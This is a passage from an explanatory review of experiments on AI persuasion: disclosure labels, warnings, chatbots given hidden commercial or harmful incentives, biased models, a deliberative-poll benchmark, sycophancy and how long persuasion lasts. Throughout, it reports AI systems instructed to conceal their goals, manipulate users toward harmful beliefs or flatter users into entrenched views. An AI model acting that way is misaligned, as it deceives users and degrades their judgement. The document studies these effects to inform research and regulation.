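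Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. According to the version published in 2026, 92% of those who saw a label believed it. The labels therefore changed people's beliefs about the author, but they had almost no effect on persuasion.

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports mixed earlier findings. In one experiment it describes, people judged arguments less persuasive when labeled as AI-written than when labeled as human-written. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the later result, because how persuasive people find a message can differ from how much it changes their beliefs.

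Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. The week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a notice of this kind on 1,500 British adults in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). Their chatbot had the most persuasive instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues' study, which told it to use facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal. It moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. But the label gave people almost no new information, because 98–99% of every group knew they had talked with an AI. Among those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

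### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed another group the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. This group's opinions moved by only 6.3 points. These participants reported more counterarguments and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so they didn't simply give up on the conversation.

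All the groups knew that the chatbot came from "a campaign promoting this policy", so people without the extra disclosure could also have guessed which side it would take. Perhaps people were put off by reading that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the disclosure's parts. They also chose 60 issues on which AI had previously been especially persuasive, so the reduction may differ on other issues.

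*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a more general warning. In a few sentences, the warning explained that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue. In one of the two studies, another group read both the warning and which position the AI would argue for.

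| | Housing study | Study of 15 political topics |
|---|---|---|
| American participants | 1,992 | 1,216 |
| Model | GPT-4.1, using facts or emotional appeals | Grok 4.5 |
| Topics | Denser housing and zoning | Gun background checks, the minimum wage, the death penalty and 12 others |
| Change in persuasion after the general warning | −1.8 points (−2.9 to −0.7) | −3.2 points (−6.5 to 0.0) |
| Change after the general warning plus the AI's aim | Not tested | −3.5 points (−6.9 to −0.1) |

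Combining the studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48% (37% to 60%). Adding the AI's specific aim to the warning made no detectable difference, but each group had about 400 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

The figure of 48% depends on how one averages. When the researchers combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift in opinion by 2.1 points, only a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift toward the AI's position without a warning. The two averages weight the topics differently, so they need not agree. Because the AI argued against nearly everyone's starting position, some of the 8.4 points is also probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent. The paper has not yet gone through peer review. The evidence that a warning weakens political persuasion is fairly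 good, but 48% is a rough estimate of how much.

### Warnings and accurate beliefs

A warning is less useful if it also makes people resist accurate information. Orchinik and Rand did not test this, because their political topics had reasonable arguments on both sides. General trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points in their study, too little to distinguish from chance. But someone warned that AI may be trying to manipulate them can still trust it for recipes while dismissing accurate evidence about vaccines.

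DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, come closer to testing it. They had GPT-4.1 argue against economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and told it not to invent evidence. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored the other political party. The strongest version of this message added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

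Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strongest one, a reduction in persuasion of 28% (16% to 40%). Without a warning, 34.4% of people who had strongly held the misconception abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning. These participants wrote and argued more. They seem to have used the warning as a reason to defend their original view, although the AI was arguing for the consensus among academic economists.

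The warning was about political bias, so simply stating the AI's aim might weaken persuasion less. In *Just the Facts*, announcing that aim did not clearly weaken debunking. Warnings can weaken accurate persuasion, but it isn't clear how much the general warning about persuasion would.

Whether a warning helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an AI moves people 12 points towards whichever side it argues for, and a warning cuts this to 6. If the AI argues for the true side three-quarters of the time, people move towards the truth by an average of 0.75 × 12 − 0.25 × 12 = 6 points without the warning and 3 with it. If it argues for the true side only a quarter of the time, the warning reduces the average move away from the truth from 6 points to 3. A warning that weakens both sides equally helps only if the AI is wrong more often than right. To help when the AI is usually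 right, a warning would have to reduce the AI's influence more when it argues for the false side than when it argues for the true one.

### Hidden incentives

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested labels when the AI had something to sell. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the books in an online shop to be "sponsored". The detection score below is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across people. People who noticed no promotion counted as zero.

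| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search results with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

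The labels and warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but the drop was not statistically significant. A rough interval from the published standard errors runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the labels may have had some effect. When the chatbot had to hide its efforts to persuade, it was harder to detect but also much less persuasive.

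In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 British and American participants asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday topics such as investing, loneliness or online privacy. The AI had a hidden incentive in four of the six conditions, which varied whether the incentive was harmful or beneficial to the user and whether the AI used the person's profile. For someone asking whether to invest, the harmful incentive was to encourage more investment even when it was risky.

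Across all conditions, beliefs changed by an average of 15.7 points, but this figure counts rises and falls alike. If half the participants' beliefs had risen by 16 points and half had fallen by 16, the figure would be 16 even though the average belief had not changed. It also includes people whose AI had no hidden incentive, so it isn't a treatment effect. The better evidence is that giving the AI a harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that people would move towards the harmful belief. If 30% would have moved that way anyway, doubling the odds would raise the share to 46%.

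Shen and colleagues also tested what predicted the size of the change. Existing automated methods for detecting manipulative language barely predicted it. Only a general rating of persuasiveness had a significant correlation, at 0.14. Language models that predicted the person's final rating from the conversation did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, and information about the person's background and personality added little.

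Even so, the best model's predictions were wrong by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for everyone would have been wrong by 15.7 points, the average size of the change. A developer therefore couldn't rely on these methods to find the conversations that had influenced people most.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

If manipulation is hidden influence, disclosing the AI's aim should remove it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosure removed about half of the persuasion, which suggests that the rest did not depend on hiding the aim. The half that disclosure removed was not necessarily illegitimate. People who learn that an AI would argue for the same side regardless of the evidence have good reason to trust its selection of facts less, but they might also resist out of annoyance and give good evidence too little weight.

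Disclosure can't make every kind of influence acceptable either. A chatbot that announces "I want you to support this policy" and then invents a crime figure still misleads its listener, who knows the aim but, as the fact-checking results suggest, probably won't notice that the figure is false. One could fairly reply that the theory still covers this case because the invention is itself hidden, but then stating the AI's aim is not enough to make its influence open.

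Hidden aims also probably don't always make influence manipulative. In Shen and colleagues' study, some of the hidden incentives favored the user's well-being. An AI that quietly encourages a lonely person to call a friend seems less objectionable than one that quietly encourages dependence on itself, though both conceal something. Hiding the aim is a wrong that needs a justification, but whether the AI is accurate and whether it exploits the person's weaknesses must be judged separately.

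People's sense of being manipulated is a poor guide to how much a chatbot has persuaded them. Participants rated Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot as more manipulative when they knew its instructions, although it persuaded them less. The other participants had less reason to call it manipulative because the researchers hid its aim from them.

### When disclosure changes nothing

When a disclosure leaves persuasion unchanged, people may be accepting the arguments on their merits, or they may know about the influence and still be unable to resist it. They may also have already known what was disclosed, or taken little notice of it. People in the British study already knew what the AI label disclosed, and many shoppers failed to identify promoted books even when the books were labeled.

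The messages about little-discussed policies are a better test, since many readers didn't know who had written them. Even there, readers could reasonably ignore the label, because who wrote an argument has little bearing on whether it is sound. The writer's aim, however, may explain which facts are missing.

Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly varying both the disclosure and the quality of the arguments, and checking that people understood the disclosure. If listeners judge arguments on their merits, strong arguments should persuade them much more than weak ones, even when they know the AI's aim. If weak arguments work nearly as well, knowing the aim does little to protect listeners. Researchers could also give some participants a search engine, time to use it and a payment for accurate answers. If invented claims then persuaded those participants far less, the likely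 problem would be that people otherwise lack a practical way to check them.

Researchers could also ask participants again after revealing everything, as the shopping study did. Once shoppers learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that the chatbot had tried to persuade. About a third had kept their book at first, so this was roughly one in seven of them. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so the labels had apparently left out something that mattered to their choice. Most people still stood by their decision, but keeping a book they had already chosen takes less thought than reconsidering a political opinion.

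### Consent to a study and consent to influence

People in these experiments had agreed to take part in research, which isn't the same as agreeing to let an AI change their minds. Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had already said they would join studies involving deception, and let them withdraw their data after the debriefing. Shen and colleagues told participants they wouldn't hear every detail in advance, and revealed the hidden incentive at the end. Ethics committees approved both studies. This can justify a short deception with limited risks, because the participants knowingly accepted some secrecy and a committee had checked what it involved.

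Ordinary users usually have none of these protections. When they accept a chatbot's terms of service, they don't learn that a campaign has paid for a particular conversation, and nobody debriefs them afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors but don't cover chatbots. They would also make disclosures of purpose binding and open to audit, since a campaign could misstate its aim.

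Ordinary users who learn which side a chatbot was set up to argue for may close the window before reading its arguments, so disclosure could reduce persuasion more in ordinary use than in an experiment. It could also reduce persuasion less, because people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. Researchers could measure consent more directly by letting people choose between an AI that openly argues for one side, an AI that presents both sides, and no conversation at all. The British participants who read the chatbot's instructions came closest to an informed choice, but they had to complete two exchanges with it before they could continue the survey.

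## Conversations in which the AI was not told to persuade

Some researchers have left out the instruction to persuade in order to measure how AI influences people in ordinary use. When someone asks an assistant about a tax proposal or a quarrel with a friend, usually nobody has told the AI to change that person's mind. But it still has to choose what to mention, and it may favor one side or simply agree with the person asking.

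### DeliberationBench

If an AI has no assigned side, researchers need another standard for judging how it shifts people's opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used deliberative polls as that standard. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and take a second survey.

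The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half were about taxes, benefits, voting rules and energy. One of these was for the government to give every adult $1,000 a month. The rest were about how chatbots should behave.

In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans rated proposals on one of 12 topics, chatted with an AI, and rated the proposals again. Each person was randomly assigned a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of participants discussed their topic, and the rest chatted about travel. The instructions encouraged people to explore their own views with the AI as a discussion partner. In the topic discussions, the AI's only standing instruction was not to reveal its name or developer.

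The researchers calculated two numbers for each proposal:

AI shift = mean rating after the chat − mean rating before it

poll shift = mean rating after the deliberative poll − mean rating before it

The benchmark score is the association between these two shifts across proposals. It is positive if the proposals that gained most support in the polls also tended to gain most after the chats. An invented example with two models shows what such a score leaves out:

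| Proposal | Poll shift | Model A's shift | Model B's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | +10 | +2 | +6 |
| Free bus travel | +5 | +1 | +5 |
| Longer school day | −5 | −1 | +3 |

Both models' shifts correlate perfectly with the poll's. But Model A's shifts are only a fifth as large, and Model B raises support for the longer school day, while the poll lowered it.

In the real experiment, the association was positive for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). There was no detectable association among people who had chatted about travel, so rating the proposals twice or simply talking to a chatbot probably doesn't explain the result. But the travel group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a weak association could have gone undetected.

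Individual ratings of the political proposals changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale, and ratings of the chatbot proposals by 1.30. Like the average change in the study of hidden incentives, these figures aren't treatment effects. About 44% of people said the conversation had changed their views.

Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between the models' effects on opinion. They don't report a score for each model, so the benchmark doesn't yet rank them. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, too few to detect small differences. However, users rated DeepSeek V3.1 higher and GPT-5 lower on most qualities, such as how accurate and compelling the replies seemed.

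Opinions moved closer together in the polls but not after the AI chats. The standard deviation of the ratings fell by 0.13 points on the 0–10 scale in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats, although this increase was not significantly larger than the control group's (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't change detectably after the chats. The researchers suggest that an AI may agree with its user more readily than a human opponent would, but they didn't test this explanation.

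### Deliberative polls as a standard

Deliberative polls are attractive as a standard mainly because nobody has to decide in advance which opinion is correct. People who disagree about a wealth tax, for example, may still agree on a fair way to think about one. Participants usually learn about the subject and hear from people who disagree with them. Hewitt and colleagues also argue that participants change their minds mainly because they recognize reasons they endorse, which fits the view of autonomy as reflective endorsement.

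The results may depend on who writes the briefing materials, because a group that reads about the cost of a policy could reach a different conclusion from one that doesn't. They also depend on who agrees to spend hours discussing policy with strangers. The researchers left out immigration because opinions and facts change. All their data come from the United States, and they acknowledge that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy.

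An AI could also depart from a poll's result for a good reason, such as a study published after the poll, and this would lower its score. An AI and a briefing might rely on the same mainstream sources and leave out the same considerations, so agreement between them wouldn't show that either was balanced. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time and advise against training models to match the polls.

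The most serious problem with using the score to judge autonomy is that it relies on averages. Suppose 50 supporters of a policy start at 70 on a 0–100 scale and 50 opponents start at 30.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| After a deliberative poll | 65 | 45 | 55 |
| After talking with an AI | 85 | 25 | 55 |

The AI matches the poll exactly because the average rises by five points in both cases, even though the people in the poll moved towards each other and the people who talked with the AI moved apart. Hewitt and colleagues partly addressed this problem by checking subgroups, and they found that the association held across parties and initial attitudes. But a subgroup's average doesn't show why any one person moved. An AI could use an invented statistic to produce the same shift that a poll's participants reached by questioning experts.

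The score is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as proof that an AI's influence was legitimate. A stronger test would randomly assign people from one sample to a deliberative poll, an AI chat or neither, in the same month. Researchers could then compare the whole spread of opinions in each group, fact-check what each group heard, and ask people to explain the best argument on each side.

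### Models with an undeclared political lean

An AI that favors one side in its answers can push users toward that side without being told to persuade them. Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) with 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. All participants talked with GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. Hidden text before each message made it answer as a liberal, as a conservative or neutrally. The researchers didn't tell participants that the model might lean to one side until the end.

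In one task, people learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most used the AI like a search engine, with 81% first asking what the subject was and only about 6% asking for the AI's opinion. Their views still moved towards the AI's political lean. On subjects that conservatives tend to support, Democrats who talked with the conservative AI had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger conservative shift compared with those who talked with the neutral one. On subjects that liberals tend to support, the odds were about four times as high for both Democrats and Republicans.

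The neutral AI also shifted members of both parties in the liberal direction on policies that liberals tend to support, and the liberal AI had no detectable further effect. Fisher and colleagues had no group without an AI, so it's unclear whether the neutral model leaned liberal or whether people liked these policies more once they knew what they were.

In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services, and they could revise their budget after hearing the AI's feedback. Democrats who talked with the conservative AI cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal AI cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Nearly half of the participants asked for the AI's opinion in this task, so they invited some influence, but they didn't know about its political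 bias and so couldn't allow for it.

People who noticed the bias changed their views about as much as people who didn't. This is weaker evidence than the main results, because the researchers didn't randomly assign who noticed.

### A spoken conversation about feminism

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) compared spoken conversations with AI that had been assigned a side and AI that had not. The 616 participants, recruited in Britain, gave their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far).

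Three groups talked aloud for about ten minutes with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since retired. For one group, the AI had no assigned position. For the other two, it had instructions to maintain one of the two positions where tenable, but not to persuade. The control group didn't talk to an AI and recorded a short statement of their views.

| Conversation | Effect compared with the control group |
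|---|---|
| AI maintains that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
| AI has no assigned position | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |
| AI maintains that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |

On a 0–100 scale, the AI with no assigned position would have moved people by 3.7 points, less than half the average effect of AIs told to persuade in the British policy experiments. The AI moved people more if they had started closer to "too far".

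Frantzi and colleagues think that training made GPT-4o lean towards "not far enough". They acknowledge that good arguments for the other position may be harder to find, in which case even an impartial adviser would move people in the same direction. Social pressure could also explain part of the shift. Someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing women's equality may be less willing to say that feminism has gone too far, and recording a short statement probably doesn't create the same pressure.

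The AI also argued differently for the two sides. Frantzi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the transcripts, after checking its judgments against human ones. GPT-4o addressed the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but only 25% when it argued the opposite. In the second case it also changed the subject and hedged more often, so people who disagreed had little chance to test their reasons against a direct reply.

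Gemini classified 98% of the conversations without an assigned position as sycophantic, meaning the AI affirmed the user's view or softened its objections so much that it effectively left the view unchallenged. People's opinions still moved in one direction on average, so an AI can influence its users even when it is agreeable.

The researchers found no association between sycophancy and opinion change. This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect, because only about one in ten conversations across the three groups lacked sycophancy, and the researchers did not randomly assign it. Sycophancy was strongly associated with how persuasive people found the AI and how close they thought it was to their own views. People's impressions of a conversation may therefore depend more on the AI's sycophancy than on how much their opinions changed.

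### AI that agrees with its users

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested the effects of sycophancy by varying it in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, an AI based on GPT-4o discussed gun control with three groups. It affirmed the views of one group, challenged those of another, and had no special instructions for the third. A control group talked with the AI about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

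Conversations with the sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with the disagreeable AI did the opposite. People considered the sycophantic AI unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. In the third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, some versions of the AI gave facts and others only validated or disagreed. The effects on extremity and certainty came mainly from one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

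These results concern AI that was instructed to agree. The AI without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers then tested ordinary sycophancy in a wider range of choices. In March 2026, their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and inflation. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after chatting with a standard AI or a more sycophantic one. Both versions ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

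The standard AI was already sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the way the person was leaning. To measure its effect, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned towards a higher choice, such as investing more, with people who leaned towards a lower one:

change in polarization = (effect on people leaning high) − (effect on people leaning low)

The standard AI lowered the choices of people leaning high by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning low by 0.103. Polarization therefore fell by about 0.22, which closed roughly a fifth of the original gap between the two groups. Part of this fall may come from the three decisions with only two options, where people already at one end can move only towards the other. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choices for those three decisions, polarization fell by 0.13.

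In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that a sycophantic AI would push people further apart. The standard AI didn't, probably because 38% of the considerations it raised still went against the person's leaning, and some were probably new to them. People also made smaller errors on questions with correct answers after talking with it. With the more sycophantic version, the share of considerations supporting the person's leaning rose to 77%, and the AI no longer brought choices closer together, though it didn't push them significantly further apart either.

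The two sets of experiments are compatible. Someone who has just read the rules of an investment game has probably overlooked something, so even a slightly one-sided adviser can help them, while someone who has argued about abortion for years has already heard most of the opposing case. There is good evidence that an AI can entrench people's political views if a developer or user makes it agreeable enough, but little evidence so far that standard models do so in one conversation.

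The effects may be larger in personal matters. In three experiments with 2,405 people, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison AI was instructed not to be sycophantic. Part of the difference could therefore come from that AI making people more willing to apologize.

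### Confirming a view without changing it

Suppose a tenant is 70% sure that she is in the right in a dispute with her landlord. She believes that an AI agrees with 80% of people who are right and 20% of people who are wrong. When it agrees with her, Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by four, from 7:3 to 28:3, and her confidence rises to about 90%. But if the AI agrees with 90% of people whether they are right or wrong, its agreement is not evidence, and she should have stayed at 70%. Her reasoning was sound, but she was wrong about how often the AI agrees with people. People who regard a sycophantic AI as unbiased are likely to make the same mistake.

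An experiment could easily miss this. If the landlord also consults the same AI and becomes surer of himself, the two changes cancel out in an average of who people think is right. A slider that records someone's position may also miss a change in how certain they are or how willing they are to hear the other side.

Agreement can also prevent a change that should have happened. Suppose the tenant's confidence would have fallen from 70% to 40% if the AI had mentioned a clause in her lease, but the AI praises her reasoning instead and she stays at 70%. The treatment effect is zero compared with no conversation, but 30 points compared with an honest adviser. She asked for help in assessing her reasons and didn't get it, so the conversation failed to support her epistemic autonomy even though her belief didn't change.

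Some evidence suggests that conversations with AI can raise people's confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with feedback from an AI. A standard chatbot made them more confident without bringing them closer to the rule. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic AI raised people's certainty more than the standard one did, but seems to have reduced their errors less.

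An AI's agreement is a problem when it doesn't depend on whether the view is any good and the user takes it for an assessment. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness fits this case, because the AI satisfies the user without regard to whether the user has been shown a reason. But if the tenant is right, an AI that tells her so gives her useful information. Agreement is also acceptable if she wants encouragement before a difficult phone call and knows that this is all she is getting.

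Researchers can detect such agreement by presenting the same question from opposite sides. Conlon and Schwardmann's standard AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given consideration when it supported the user's leaning than when it opposed it. To measure how this harms users, an experiment would need a third group that talks with an AI instructed to give the strongest considerations on both sides. Afterwards, all participants could try to state the best argument against their own view. If people who had talked with the agreeable AI did worse, the conversation would have left them less able to revise their beliefs, even if their ratings hadn't changed.

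## Follow-up surveys, real actions and use outside a paid study

Most of the opinion changes described so far come from ratings that people gave within minutes of a conversation. These ratings didn't commit participants to anything, and researchers had usually paid them to talk. To learn how much these conversations might matter in ordinary life, researchers have surveyed people again weeks or months later, offered them real petitions and real money, and advertised a chatbot to the public.

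### Two ways to estimate persistence

The direct way to estimate persistence is to survey both groups again and compare the two treatment effects:

persistence = treatment effect at follow-up ÷ immediate treatment effect

The immediate and follow-up effects should be measured in the same people, because those who return for the follow-up may have responded differently to the conversation than those who don't. This comparison is imprecise, though, because detecting an effect that has shrunk to a third of its original size takes about nine times as many people, and follow-up surveys have fewer people than the original experiment.

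For the US election experiment, Lin and colleagues therefore preregistered another method. They measured how well each person's immediate change predicted their change more than a month later:

late change = a + b × (immediate change) + c × (first rating) + error

The researchers interpret *b* as the share of the immediate change that lasted, and estimate it at 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44). They also simulated 400 combinations of sample size, effect size and decay. Estimating *b* gave a significant result in 85% of the simulations, while comparing the groups at follow-up did so in 41%.

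But *b* describes how two changes are related, and the conversation may not have caused either. A voter whose usual rating is 50 might carelessly answer 40 before the conversation, then 50 right after it and 50 again a month later. Her ten-point change would have lasted in full, even though the AI did not persuade her.

Adjusting for the first rating doesn't solve this. Suppose people's usual ratings have a standard deviation of 20, every answer includes a random error with a standard deviation of 5, and the AI persuades nobody. The regression would then give:

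b = 20² ÷ (2 × 20² + 5²) = 400 ÷ 825 ≈ 0.48

Nearly half of a nonexistent effect would appear to persist. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because they treated every immediate change as an effect of the AI. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational but consider confounding very unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. The short gap rules out most outside events but not errors in the first rating.

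The researchers also estimated the treatment effect by comparing the groups directly. At follow-up, the gap between people who had talked with the pro-Trump AI and those who had talked with the pro-Harris AI was about 0.75 points, or 26% of its original size, and was not statistically significant. This estimate is similar to the other one, which is not a treatment effect.

For vote choice, the share choosing Harris still differed by 3.0 percentage points between the groups (interval 0.4 to 5.5), almost as much as on the first day. The difference in the share choosing Trump had fallen to 0.0 (−2.6 to 2.6). It is hard to see why one effect would last and the other disappear, so chance probably explains much of the contrast.

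### People who don't come back

About 16% of participants in the US election experiment didn't return for the follow-up survey. When Lin and colleagues assumed that these people had gone back to their original views, the estimated effect (*b*) fell from 0.34 to 0.25.

Dropout can bias a follow-up even when both groups return at the same rate. Suppose 80% of each group comes back. The missing people in the control group were busy, while those in the persuasion group stayed away because they later decided that the AI had misled them. The follow-up then misses the people in the persuasion group whose views had changed back, so the effect looks more durable than it was.

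One remedy is to give more weight to returning participants who resemble those who didn't return. If people with a certain age, starting belief and immediate response had a 50% chance of returning, each one who did return counts twice. This corrects for differences that the researchers recorded, but not for resentment that developed after the first survey.

### What the follow-ups found

The table compares follow-ups of AI conversations with results for ordinary fact-checks. Alexander Coppock and co-authors tested the fact-checks in eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election. The table uses the corrected results from *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*.

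| Study | Time since the conversation or message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking of conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues, corrected in 2026 | 2 months | Effect still present; the corrected abstract gives no percentage |
| British policy issues, Hackenburg and colleagues | 1 month | 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect left, in two sets of conversations |
| US election, Lin and colleagues | More than a month | *b* of 0.34; treatment effect 26% of its original size, not significant |
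| Immigration policy, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* | 5 weeks | Chatbot: 0.36 to 0.21 on a 5-point scale; video of a human: 0.35 to 0.20 |
| Kirk assassination, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* | 1 month | No detectable effect on beliefs about a new event; 3.3-point fall in general conspiracy beliefs, not significant after weighting for dropout |
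| AI and human persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 5 to 10 months | AI: 12.9 to 1.9 points (14% left); humans: 7.3 to 0.4 points (5% left) |
| Written fact-checks, Coppock and co-authors | 1 week | 48.9% of the effect left |
| Written fact-checks, Coppock and co-authors | More than 2 weeks | 34.3% left, not distinguishable from zero |

The Kirk follow-up differs from the others in the table because it measured other beliefs rather than beliefs about Kirk's death. The researchers asked about a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan, which happened two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, and about general conspiracy beliefs, such as that hidden groups control world events. The debunking conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about the church attack (a fall of 0.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 3.3 to a rise of 2.4). General conspiracy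 beliefs fell by 3.3 points, or 2.3 points after weighting.

The researchers also used the correlational method and found that 12% of the immediate change in people's beliefs about Kirk was visible in their beliefs about the church attack, and 19% in their general conspiracy beliefs. The share didn't differ significantly between people who had talked about Kirk and people in the control groups, as one would expect if *b* picks up changes from any source. The researchers call these results only suggestive.

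Their earlier study gave a more positive result. Two months after the attempt on Trump's life, the researchers asked participants about a second apparent attempt. Debunking had roughly halved the odds that a believer would say only a powerful few would ever know the truth about it. If half of the control group said this, about a third of the debunking group would. The evidence that debunking makes people more skeptical of later conspiracy theories is mixed, and neither follow-up shows how long the reduction in the original belief lasted.

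In the immigration experiment, the chatbot's effect faded at almost the same rate as that of a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported the policy, so lasting influence is not unique to AI. How much of the chatbot's effect remained depended on the measure. On the average of three policy questions, 57% remained. On the share of people supporting lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, less than 40% remained, as the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5.

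The errata on fact-checks show why relying on a single persistence figure is risky. The original article reported that 66% of the effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two. Those numbers came from an earlier version of the analysis, and a copying mistake in the code had made the later effect look significant. The average of 34.3% also represents hardly any of the individual fact-checks. The researchers followed six claims for more than two weeks, and the correction of one kept almost its whole effect, while the other five corrections had no detectable effect left. The averages for AI could similarly combine a few conversations that people remember for a long time with many that have no lasting effect.

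### The rate of decay

The British policy experiments suggest that AI persuasion loses about 60% of its effect in the first month. If it kept losing 60% of what remained every month, the share left after ten months would be:

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%

In the comparison of AI with human persuaders, about 14% remained after 5 to 10 months, with a median of 10. Even after five months, a steady loss of 60% would leave only 1%. A slower steady rate doesn't fit either, because a loss of 18% a month would leave 14% after ten months but 82% after one. A better fit comes from assuming that most of the effect fades quickly and the rest slowly:

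| Assumed loss | Left after 1 month | After 5 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% every month | 40% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 18% every month | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| Three-quarters of the effect loses 80% a month, the rest 6% | 39% | 18% | 13% |

The numbers in the last row are invented to fit, and many others would also fit. They show only that an effect can shrink a lot early on and a small part of it can still last for most of a year.

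The two observed figures come from different studies, so they aren't enough to establish how the effect fades over time. The one-month figure is for GPT-4o in late 2024 or early 2025, while the later one comes mostly from newer models arguing for ten positions that champion debaters had chosen as easy to defend. Many participants in that second study had several conversations, and the researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up. The estimate of the remaining effect, 1.9 points, is also imprecise (0.4 to 3.3), so the share left could be from about 3% to 26%. To measure the rate, researchers would have to follow one group and survey random subsets of it after one, three, six and twelve months.

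### Why a belief lasts or fades

A lasting change in belief may suggest that the person thought it through, since some psychology research finds that attitudes people form with little thought tend to fade sooner. It is also hard to explain an effect that lasts for months if participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

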